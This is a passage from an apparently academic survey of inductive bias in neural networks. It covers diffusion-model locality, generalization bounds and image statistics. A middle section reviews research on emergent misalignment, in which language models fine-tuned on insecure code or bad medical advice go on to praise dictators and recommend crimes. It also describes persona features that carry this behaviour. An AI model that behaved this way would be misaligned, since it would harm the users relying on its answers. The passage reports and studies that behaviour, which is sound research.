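The rival formula is the most accurate of the formulas on all three datasets. Even the Wiener filter, which contains no patches, beats Kamb and Ganguli's formula on each of them. The last row shows that two networks with different starting weights generate almost the same digits from the same noise. The data and the shared training procedure therefore nearly determine the result, but the best formula captures only about half of the variation.

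Kamb and Ganguli's formula reached an r² of 0.90 for a U-Net on CIFAR-10 in their own test, but only 0.30 in the test by Lukoianov and colleagues. The two studies used different U-Nets and numbers of steps, and apparently different definitions of r², since only the second study's can fall below zero. Lukoianov and colleagues also describe the formula with patches from any position, which Kamb and Ganguli had found to be the weaker choice for a U-Net trained on faces. The lower score therefore does not mean that the first result was wrong, and the rankings within each table are more informative than comparisons between the tables.

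### Similar images, different carriers

The two formulas can predict similar images because they have almost the same structure. Both average training images with weights that depend on a comparison of selected pixels, and they differ mainly in how they select those pixels. In varied photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, a pixel correlates most with its close neighbors, and this pattern is much the same across the image. The Wiener filter therefore selects a compact area around each pixel, similar to a square patch.

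Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, describe a general class of predictors that includes both formulas as special cases. The class has three settings: which pixels count in a comparison, which output pixels the result applies to, and which images the prediction draws on. When they replaced the all-or-nothing selection of pixels with graded weights fitted to a trained network, the prediction error on CIFAR-10 fell for all three of the earlier methods they tried. The fitted weights also resembled the smooth Wiener filter more closely than the cutoff version of that filter did.

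Niedoba and colleagues distinguish finding the biases responsible for what these networks do from describing the resulting function. A closer match to the network's images is evidence that a formula describes the function well, but it cannot settle which biases are responsible, because a formula can describe a function correctly whatever produced it.

Experiments that change one factor at a time are better evidence, and they show that both the data and the architecture can affect what a network learns. Adding the W to the data changed the pattern even though the architecture stayed the same. In Kamb and Ganguli's experiments, a ResNet and a U-Net trained on the same pictures of faces matched different versions of the formula. The ResNet's limit of 17 by 17 pixels is a restriction in Mitchell's sense, and no correlation in the data can extend it within a single step. The U-Net has no such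 limit, so its locality can only be a preference.

The data also cannot be the whole explanation. The copying formula uses the same training images as the Wiener filter, with the same correlations, and fits the training objective better. The Wiener filter is the best solution only if the denoiser must be linear. Lukoianov and colleagues cite several studies in which trained diffusion models behave almost linearly, especially at high noise levels, but the correlations do not explain why a large network should do so. That tendency is itself an inductive bias, and U-Nets and transformers might share it. The similarity between the two architectures is therefore good evidence that convolution is not the only source of locality, but it is not good evidence against a bias in the networks or their training.

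The revised abstract of Lukoianov and colleagues partly allows for this. They deny that locality is due to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, but they give architectures the "primary role" of capturing the locality patterns in the data.

### Work from 2026

Later papers still disagree. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) agrees with Lukoianov and colleagues and applies their analysis to a training method that hides part of each image. It calculates that, for a linear denoiser, this method weakens accidental correlations between pixels and so changes which pixels matter. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) instead builds on Kamb and Ganguli's formula and repeats their view that the architecture prevents the network from memorizing. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) lists several possible causes, including locality and equivariance from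 both data and architecture, implicit regularization, and a preference for wave-like patterns adapted to the images.

Studies differ on how much the result depends on the particular training images. Niedoba and colleagues cite work in which models trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset generated nearly identical images from the same noise. This suggests that the networks respond to statistics that the parts share. But *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that two models trained on different sets of faces began to diverge before either model's error on new images started to rise. Each was moving toward its own training images while still appearing to generalize by the usual measure. A simple model with no training showed the same effect on artificial data, so the effect requires neither a network's inductive bias nor SGD.

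Neither formula includes the length of training, which these results suggest could matter. Kamb reports in a talk abstract, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, that his theory also predicts the images that more powerful diffusion models produce early in their training.

### The four questions applied to locality

Kamb and Ganguli's measurement of the bias is only partly independent of the behavior the bias explains. The patch sizes come from the same trained network whose images the formula predicts, though from different runs. The Wiener filter is more independent, because one can calculate it from the training images before any network exists.

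The two groups disagree about where the locality comes from. In the small ResNet, the architecture sets a firm limit on locality, while in U-Nets and transformers, correlations in the training images seem to determine most of its shape. The mechanism sketch still doesn't explain what keeps these networks from memorizing the training images.

Changing the padding and adding a W each had the effect that the corresponding account implies. For the W, the account predicted both that a new pattern would appear and what shape it would have. A further experiment could combine the two accounts by adding a W much wider than 17 pixels and training both architectures on the result. The U-Net should become sensitive to the whole letter, and the ResNet only to the part within its reach. Researchers could then measure how much this difference changes the finished images.

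The dispute was possible because any generated image could have counted against either formula. Kamb and Ganguli had claimed that the patches were square and the same size at every position, and that convolution was the reason. Lukoianov and colleagues could therefore look for sensitivity patterns of another shape, find them in networks trained on faces, and test a different formula with the same kind of comparison. An appeal to inductive bias alone would have given a rival no predictions to improve on, because it would have been consistent with the centered faces, the transformer and the added W.

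## Language models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training: measuring why the broader solution wins

In most of the cases so far, training started from random weights. Fine-tuning instead continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, so a bias in the resulting model may come from what it learned before.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

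A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

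As controls, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure answers to the same requests, and others on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. Neither control produced much broad misalignment, so flawed code by itself cannot be the cause. But the second result may not hold for every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated that control on a model with 14 billion weights and found that 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

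The training examples contain only code, so a model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved as before would fit them too. Saying that the inductive bias of fine-tuning favored the general solution over this narrow one is a bare appeal to inductive bias, because it restates the finding without explaining it.

### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues needed a narrow solution for comparison before they could study what makes the general one preferable. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), they used bad medical advice instead of code. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

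Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. Reducing it to a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned by adding a penalty to the training objective. They wrote parallel examples about other subjects, such as finance, and penalized the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on them. KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next word, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the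 general questions. The model can therefore learn the narrow solution, so its preference for the general one is not a restriction in Mitchell's sense.

With a weaker penalty, some models only appeared narrow. They gave no misaligned answers until Soligo and colleagues scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. Fine-tuning had evidently moved these models toward general misalignment, but too little to affect their answers.

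Soligo and colleagues made narrow and general solutions of three sizes. The smallest is a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to the model's internal activity at one layer. The other two use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains an addition to them, the product BA of two thin matrices. This product has rank at most 1 in one case and at most 32 in the other.

They then ran three tests:

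- **Efficiency.** They multiplied each solution by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each resulting norm. The general solutions reached a lower loss, and usually did so at a smaller norm.
- **Stability.** They replaced each vector or matrix x by √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for instance, 80 percent of x remains. The loss of the narrow solutions rose faster in all three sizes.
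- **Removing the penalty.** They continued training from a narrow solution without the penalty. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA solutions went back to general misalignment.

A 2026 version of this work keeps the main conclusion that the broad solution has lower loss and is more stable. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that this version also compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights.

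### What the lower loss explains

The general solutions' lower loss is partly a result of the experiment's design. They came from minimizing the training loss alone, while the narrow solutions came from minimizing the training loss plus a penalty. Adding a penalty usually makes a solution fit the data somewhat worse, whatever is being penalized. A useful control would add an equally strong penalty unrelated to misalignment and measure how much the loss rises.

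The third test is less open to this objection. Once the penalty was gone, the misalignment spread beyond medical advice, even though training could have lowered the loss by fitting the bad medical advice more closely and leaving the rest of the model's behavior alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other ways to reach a narrow solution by varying how the step size changes during LoRA training on risky financial advice. None of their schedules gave a clearly better aligned model at a similar or lower training loss.

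If the general solution really fits the training data better than the narrow one, then inductive bias in the strict sense did not decide between them, because it only decides between solutions that fit equally well. That leaves the question of why a change that affects every subject fits medical examples better than one confined to medicine. In the comments on the 2025 post, a co-author suggests that the narrow model needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that this check sometimes fails.

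Such failures raise the loss sharply, because the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer. For example, if each answer is a single choice and the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 when the check works, which is 95 percent of the time, and 0.001 when it fails. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.83.

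Another commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so the check should rarely fail. The author offered the idea as a hypothesis, without an experiment to support it.

GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and the discussion also suggests that a model may absorb that instruction more easily than it learns a rule with a condition attached. This can't be the whole explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, even though it had no example answers to imitate.

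### Changing the weights without changing the function

Norms already failed to describe what gradient descent prefers in matrix factorization. A more basic weakness is that both norms and measures of sensitivity to noise can change while the network's function stays exactly the same, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

Suppose a network has one ReLU unit and outputs v × max(0, wx) for an input x. Its weights are w = v = 1, and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every x. The table shows half the squared error after a small change to one weight.

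| | Norm of the weights | Error after adding 0.1 to v | Error after adding 0.1 to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, v = 1 | 1.41 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| w = 10, v = 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

The rescaled network has seven times the norm and is a hundred times as sensitive to the same change in v, yet it makes the same predictions. Dinh and colleagues prove that almost any minimum of such a network has an arbitrarily sharp equivalent. If flatness instead means the volume of the connected region where the error stays nearly constant, every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers is infinitely flat. They conclude that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain why a network predicts well.

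Most of the comparison by Soligo and colleagues avoids this problem. A steering vector has no second layer to compensate for a change in its length, so multiplying it by 10 changes what the model does. Both vectors also act on the same fixed model. In LoRA, one matrix can compensate for the other, because 10B and A/10 have the same product as B and A. This rescaling can change a norm that adds up the sizes of B and A, but not one computed from their product. The lowest loss that a solution reaches at any scale does not depend on how one measures the norm.

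Rescaling the weights also mostly leaves the noise test unaffected. If y is as long as x, the noise scales with the matrix it perturbs. In the example, raising v by 10 percent gives an output of 1.1 in both networks. For LoRA of rank 1, scaling the noise this way removes the problem completely. For rank 32, one could still enlarge a single column of B and shrink the matching row of A, which would change the test result but not the model.

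Rescaling may also be less of a concern here. Dinh and colleagues criticized explanations of why a network predicts well, which depends only on the function it computes. Soligo and colleagues ask which function training reaches, and that can depend on how the weights enter the function, as it did when the weights x and y became u² and v². A measure that also depends on how the weights enter could therefore still be the right one for their question.

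A sharpness measure is not explanatory just because layer rescaling leaves it unchanged. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure with this property, but notes that such measures can still differ in how well they track generalization.

### When the narrow solution wins

Models do not always learn the general solution. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models twice each, using rank-32 LoRA. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times, and they were among the largest. Three more became misaligned once.

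The affected models usually learned the narrow skill before they became misaligned. On average, they had acquired 93 percent of their skill at writing insecure code by the last checkpoint that showed no measurable misalignment. Training on insecure code can therefore pass through a narrow stage without an added penalty, though some of these models may only have seemed narrow, like those that Soligo and colleagues trained with a weak penalty. Under hostile prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, while the early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a model trained on secure code.

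By contrast, all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and they did so early, after 39 percent of the task learning on average. This may be partly because such advice already resembles the harmful answers that the test is designed to detect. Other forms of bad advice also have large effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8 percent for medical, 34.5 percent for financial and 27.3 percent for sports advice, on 168 questions from other fields.

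To test whether the fine-tuning method matters, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, keeping the starting weights and prompt format the same. LoRA led to 3.41 percent misaligned answers and full fine-tuning to 0.34 percent. Within LoRA, the rate fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. They infer that a small update cannot easily hold a separate mechanism for insecure code, so training uses something broader that the model already contains. This agrees with the efficiency result, because an efficient solution should matter most when the update is small. But smaller models of the same family had low rates at every rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22 percent misaligned answers.

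Another experiment used full fine-tuning on insecure code, with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. If the general solution wins because it requires a smaller change to the weights, a strong enough penalty should favor it. The rate of broadly harmful answers stayed close to zero, at 0.12 percent without the penalty and 1.12 percent with the strongest. This counts against the size of the change as a sufficient explanation, but not decisively. Each setting was run only once, and the strongest penalties also kept the model from learning to write insecure code, so it needed neither solution.

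### Features for a misaligned persona

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the model's internal activity to find what had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features and used 64 at a time. They had trained it on the activity of GPT-4o before any fine-tuning.

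The researchers first found the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activity at the middle layer, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while at most 10 percent of answers became incoherent. The most effective feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

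Wang and colleagues selected the features for their effect on misalignment, so the success of steering is not surprising in itself. A feature known only by that effect would explain little more than Argan's sleep-inducing power does. But the toxic-persona feature also has a description that comes from ordinary text, and its activity can rise before any misbehavior appears. When only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, its activity rose even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

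Later experiments support a causal role for such directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models along them and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. Steering misaligned models the other way brought them back nearly to their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

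Nadaf derived his directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had it read the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding his directions to the original model raised misalignment as high as 45.4 percent. But removing his directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it did not turn a general solution into a narrow one.

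Drake and Eberstadt found an effect in the opposite direction. While training a smaller model on bad medical advice, they steered it away from its persona direction. Average misalignment over three runs rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent, whereas steering along random directions produced rates of 15.5 to 19.4 percent. They suggest that training compensated by strengthening the persona. This may be compatible with Nadaf's result, because training can offset a fixed subtraction by strengthening what is subtracted, but it can't offset the complete removal of a direction at every step.

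### Whether the accounts compete

The persona features address what carries the misaligned behavior, and the efficiency and stability tests address why training arrives at it. Each account is incomplete without the other. Even if a persona mediated every harmful answer, that would not explain why training did not produce a model that used the persona only for medical questions. Soligo and colleagues leave open why language models have such an efficient representation of general misalignment.

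Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism by which narrow training could make a model broadly harmful. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character lowers the loss by making the harmful training answers more probable, but it also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

Drake and Eberstadt measured this connection by calculating how fast the training loss changes as the model's activity moves along the persona direction. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, moving toward the persona lowered the loss at a rate of 0.52, compared with 0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. They also measured the rate after full fine-tuning on four datasets.

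| Training data | How explicit the harm is | Rate of change in loss | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7 |

Ranking the four datasets by rate of change gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment, while ranking them by how explicit the harm is gives a different order. But the rates come from models that had already finished training, so they are not forecasts, and a random ranking of four datasets would match the misalignment order 1 time in 24.

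*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more, which fits this account. However, Wang and colleagues found comparable misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Drake and Eberstadt also found that fine-tuning moved models about equally far back toward their state before safety training, whether the code was secure or insecure and whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Only LoRA on insecure code moved the models toward the persona. Erosion may therefore accompany emergent misalignment without being enough to cause it.

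All these accounts also treat the general solution as more uniform than it may be. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misbehavior in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

### The four questions applied to emergent misalignment

The tests of efficiency and stability use only the loss on the training examples, so they don't require asking the model any unrelated questions. They do require a finished narrow solution and a finished general one. Nadaf's directions are independent in a stronger sense, since he obtained them before any harmful fine-tuning.

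The evidence best supports the explanation that the model learns the broader solution through a set of internal directions it had before fine-tuning. How strongly fine-tuning relies on these directions depends on the examples, the size of the model and the rank of the update. No one yet knows why the original training made them so effective, although the stories about villains in its data are a plausible source.

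Several interventions worked as expected from the accounts. Steering both increased and reduced misalignment, and removing the KL penalty brought back the general solution. But penalizing distance from the original weights did not have the effect expected from a preference for small changes, and steering away from the persona during training made misalignment worse.

Researchers could test the efficiency account directly in Qwen2.5-32B, which usually stays narrow after full fine-tuning on insecure code, by forcing a general solution and comparing it with the narrow one. If the general solution still had lower loss and withstood noise better, those two properties could not explain why the model usually stays narrow. Drake and Eberstadt's broader account is harder to refute. Full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o, and they attribute the difference between the two models to how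 close the task lies to general misalignment inside each one. They acknowledge that they cannot measure this distance in GPT-4o. Until someone can, almost any outcome in a new model would be consistent with some distance.

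## Why the preferred function should predict well

Why training produced a particular function and why that function is right about new cases are separate questions. In the matrix completion experiments, the second was easy to answer because the researchers had generated low-rank matrices and the optimizer happened to favor low rank. But no one designed photographs of frogs and trucks to match the bias of a convolutional network. If such a network favors simple functions, we still need a reason to expect simple functions to classify photographs correctly.

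Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning leave out this reason, and that the word "simplicity" hides the omission.

### What classical theory proves

Classical theory is about the gap between a function's error on the training examples and its error on new ones. For a single function fixed in advance, the gap is usually small, much as a poll of a thousand people usually comes close to the whole population. A learner, however, picks its function after seeing the examples, and among very many functions one may fit them by luck. The theory therefore asks when the gap is small for every function in a class at once. Suppose the class has N functions and there are n training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the new cases. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no function in the class has an error on new cases that exceeds its training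 error by more than

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, this bound is about 7 percentage points for a class of 361 functions and 59 points for a class of 2^1000. For infinite classes, the theory replaces ln N with a measure of capacity, which is roughly the largest number of examples the class can label in every possible way. The central theorem is that such a guarantee exists if and only if the capacity is finite, and the guarantee gets stronger as the capacity shrinks. A learner can also use a series of increasingly large classes if it accepts some training errors in return for staying in a smaller one.

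Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this as a genuine form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. It does not depend on the world being simple. If the class contains no good function, even the best one will make many errors on new data. Because the gap between training error and error on new data is small, it will also make many training errors, and whoever trains the learner will notice.

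The theorem's guarantee also depends on the number of functions in the class, not on how simple each one is, so a hundred convoluted functions get the same guarantee as a hundred straight lines.

Large networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since they can fit random labels, and they don't accept a worse fit to get a simpler function. If 10 percent of labels are wrong in a way that nobody could predict, every classifier has an error of at least 10 percent on new cases. A network that fits all its training labels has no training error, so the gap between its two error rates is at least 10 points however much data it gets. No theorem that says this gap shrinks with more data can apply to the network, even if its predictions are as good as possible.

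### The step without a theorem

According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the newer explanations have three steps. The first is to identify a preference among the functions that fit the data perfectly, such as SGD's preference for a small norm in linear models. The second is to interpret this as a preference for simplicity. Mikhail Belkin, for example, recommends choosing the smoothest function that fits the data and calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor. The third is to assume that a preference for simplicity is good for prediction.

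In the classical case, a theorem connects small capacity to a small gap, so calling small capacity "simplicity" added nothing unproved. The newer accounts start from a property of a single function, such as a small norm or a short description, and call it simplicity. The name suggests a connection to good prediction that nobody has proved. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the newer accounts rely on the name in place of a theorem.

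A common explanation of why larger networks often predict better relies on the same assumption. The larger network's class of functions includes all of the smaller network's functions, so the simplest function that fits the data in the larger class is at least as simple as the simplest one that fits in the smaller class. That comparison is correct, but it explains better prediction only if simpler functions predict better.

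Every learner needs a bias that suits its task, but the newer accounts rely on this more than the classical theory does. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical guarantee about the gap between training error and error on new data holds in every domain, although low error also requires a suitable class. The newer explanation depends on a suitable preference from the start. Training errors also reveal when a small class is unsuitable, but a network that fits everything has none, whether or not its preference suits the task.

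### Short in one language, long in another

Calling a single function simple raises a further difficulty, because how short its description is depends on the language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 19. The training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Two functions that fit are

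f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

For the new input 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. Most people would choose f₁ because it is shorter. But suppose one language describes each function by what to add to x, and another describes it by what to add to f₂(x):

| Function | Description in the first language | Description in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | −(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) |
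| f₂ | (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) | 0 |

Both languages can describe every function, and translating between them is easy. The second seems contrived, but the three examples don't make it so.

Classical theory gives no reason to prefer either f₁ or f₂. Ebtekar and colleagues put f₁ in the class of all functions a₁x + a₀, and f₂ in the class of all functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 19² = 361 members, so both get the same guarantee against overfitting. Whichever of the two functions is true, its class works and the other fits badly.

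A standard reply is that changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. This constant hardly matters for very long data, but for any single task it can be larger than the difference one wanted to explain. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, with a suitable language, even the standard "universal" preferences for short programs can favor any chosen sequences, up to any fixed length.

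Counting adjustable numbers does not avoid the difficulty. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet their capacity is infinite. If the sign of sin(αx) determines a yes or no answer, then choosing α can produce any pattern of answers on any number of suitably placed points. Whether a function has a small norm likewise depends on how the weights enter it, as it did when the weights x and y became u² and v². Sterkenburg and colleagues infer that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias, so an explanation has to justify that choice too.

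### The case for existing bounds

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that no new theory is needed to explain why very flexible models can predict well. Wilson recommends combining a model that can express any function with a "soft inductive bias", a preference in Mitchell's sense. His running example is a polynomial with a penalty of γ^j × w_j² on the coefficient w_j of x^j, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 4 to the penalty for x² and 1,024 for x¹⁰. The model returns a line when the data lie on one, but uses the high powers to fit noise. In Wilson's comparison on three problems of varying complexity, a penalized polynomial of order 15 did as well as or better than unpenalized polynomials of orders 2 and 15 for every amount of data.

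Wilson also has a theorem that applies to such models. Give each function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For one fixed function, the probability that its error on new cases exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δP(h), the probability of failure allowed for function h, and solving for t gives the square root above. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the probability that any function exceeds its bound is at most δ. If all N functions in a class get the same weight, 1/N, the result is the classical formula. According to Mingard and colleagues, the intuition is that a bias helps when it aligns with the data, so that a function with a high prior weight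 fits the training set.

Wilson applies the bound to a network by setting P(h) to 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in the network's compressed file. The table gives the result for 50,000 training images, 95 percent confidence and no training errors.

| Function | Bits | Guaranteed maximum error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A network that compresses to 500 bytes | 4,000 | 17 |
| A network that compresses to 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 24 |
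| Any function that fits typical random labels in ten classes | at least 166,000 | no guarantee |
| A network of 1.2 million weights, stored uncompressed | 38,400,000 | no guarantee |

The figure for random labels comes from counting bits. Each label carries about 3.3 bits, and a function that reproduces all 50,000 labels usually can't be described in fewer bits than the labels themselves. The bound therefore separates networks that learned something from networks that memorized, which Zhang and colleagues had said any good measure of generalization should do. Using a more refined bound of the same family, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed, with at least 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90 percent.

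Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if functions with short descriptions under the chosen prior can fit the data. Lotfi and colleagues themselves appeal to how much structure real datasets have. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' terms, this is an assumption about the learning problem, so the theorem alone does not explain why the preferred function predicts well.

Once someone has trained a network and compressed it to a small file, the guarantee needs no further assumption that the world is simple, because the compression is a measured fact. To that extent, a theorem does connect a property of a single function to its error. But the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. It requires that the weights assigned to functions be fixed before anyone sees the data, so someone who gave f₂ a high weight in advance would get the same guarantee for f₂ that others get for f₁.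 This leaves unexplained why functions with short files, rather than some other group picked out beforehand, so often fit real data.

Wilson answers that neural networks and naturally occurring data share a bias toward short descriptions. He takes this idea from work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, and uses it to explain why one kind of network can do well on images, text and tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues want someone to argue for this claim about data.

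### The structure of photographs

The boldest way to supply the missing argument is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen comes close to this by proposing, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such a general principle is hard to believe. One could cite the success of machine learning as evidence for it, but that success is what the principle was supposed to explain.

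Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, make a more limited claim about images. They find it plausible that SGD prefers functions with a small norm, but point out that this does not explain why the preference works. They argue that it works because photographs are themselves smooth in most places. Neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object and have similar brightness, and brightness changes sharply mainly at the edges of objects.

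They take much of their evidence from photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek made in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. Let k be a spatial frequency, so that a high k means fine detail. The strength of the variation in brightness at frequency k was proportional to

1 / k^(2 − η), with η = 0.19

Doubling k therefore divides the strength by about 3.5, whatever the starting value of k. This means the pictures have the same statistics at every scale. When Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, η changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

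Ruderman explained the pattern with a model in which someone drops cardboard shapes, each painted a single shade of gray, at random on the ground. Two pixels have the same brightness if they lie on the same shape and unrelated brightnesses otherwise. How similar two pixels at a given distance tend to be then depends only on the probability that they lie on the same shape. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow the right distribution, the model produces the power law. The regularity arises because the world contains separate objects, at many sizes and distances, that partly hide one another.

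Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found similar regularities in standard training sets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The variance of the i-th principal component falls roughly as 1/i^(1 + α), with α at most 0.5 for all the real datasets. For pure noise, it hardly falls. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that a network's weight matrices have the statistics of random matrices at the start of training and develop strong correlations by the end, which also follow power laws. Batterman and Woodward conclude that networks take on the correlations in their training data.

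These measurements of the data don't depend on any network's accuracy, which makes the account much better than just saying that images suit networks. But the regularities measured most thoroughly are not enough to explain classification. Levi and Oz also constructed artificial noise that follows the same power law but contains no objects to classify. Batterman and Woodward accept that correlations between pairs of pixels can't distinguish a cat from a dog, and argue that networks must learn correlations among larger groups of pixels.

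The statistics of the images can't be the whole explanation, because the labels matter too. When Zhang and colleagues randomized the labels of CIFAR-10, the images kept all their correlations, but the networks predicted new labels no better than chance. The correct label also has to vary with the image in a regular way. Batterman and Woodward mention one relevant fact, that few photographs lie near the boundary between two classes such as cats and dogs.

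An intervention would make the resemblance between the statistics of weights and images more convincing. Researchers could train the same network on sets of images with different values of α, keeping the labeling rule as similar as possible, and see whether the weights and test accuracy change with α.

### The part that people play

Few photographs fall between cats and dogs partly because few animals do, but the people who assemble a dataset also choose its classes and can discard unclear pictures. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the possibility that collecting, sorting and standardizing data makes simple patterns available in it, so that a machine that tries very many patterns and prefers simple ones can find some. They don't mean that people put the patterns in by hand, since a network receives only the color values of pixels.

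When diffusion models were tested on centered faces, for example, the U-Net could use a pixel's position only because someone had cropped and aligned the photographs. Faces in snapshots can appear anywhere in the frame, so a network that relied on position would presumably do worse on them.

We can test this view by comparing networks on curated and uncurated data from the same source. If curation supplies most of the simplicity, the advantage of a simplicity bias should shrink on the uncurated data. But curation can't be the general explanation. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, and whoever collects it does little more than identify it as text.

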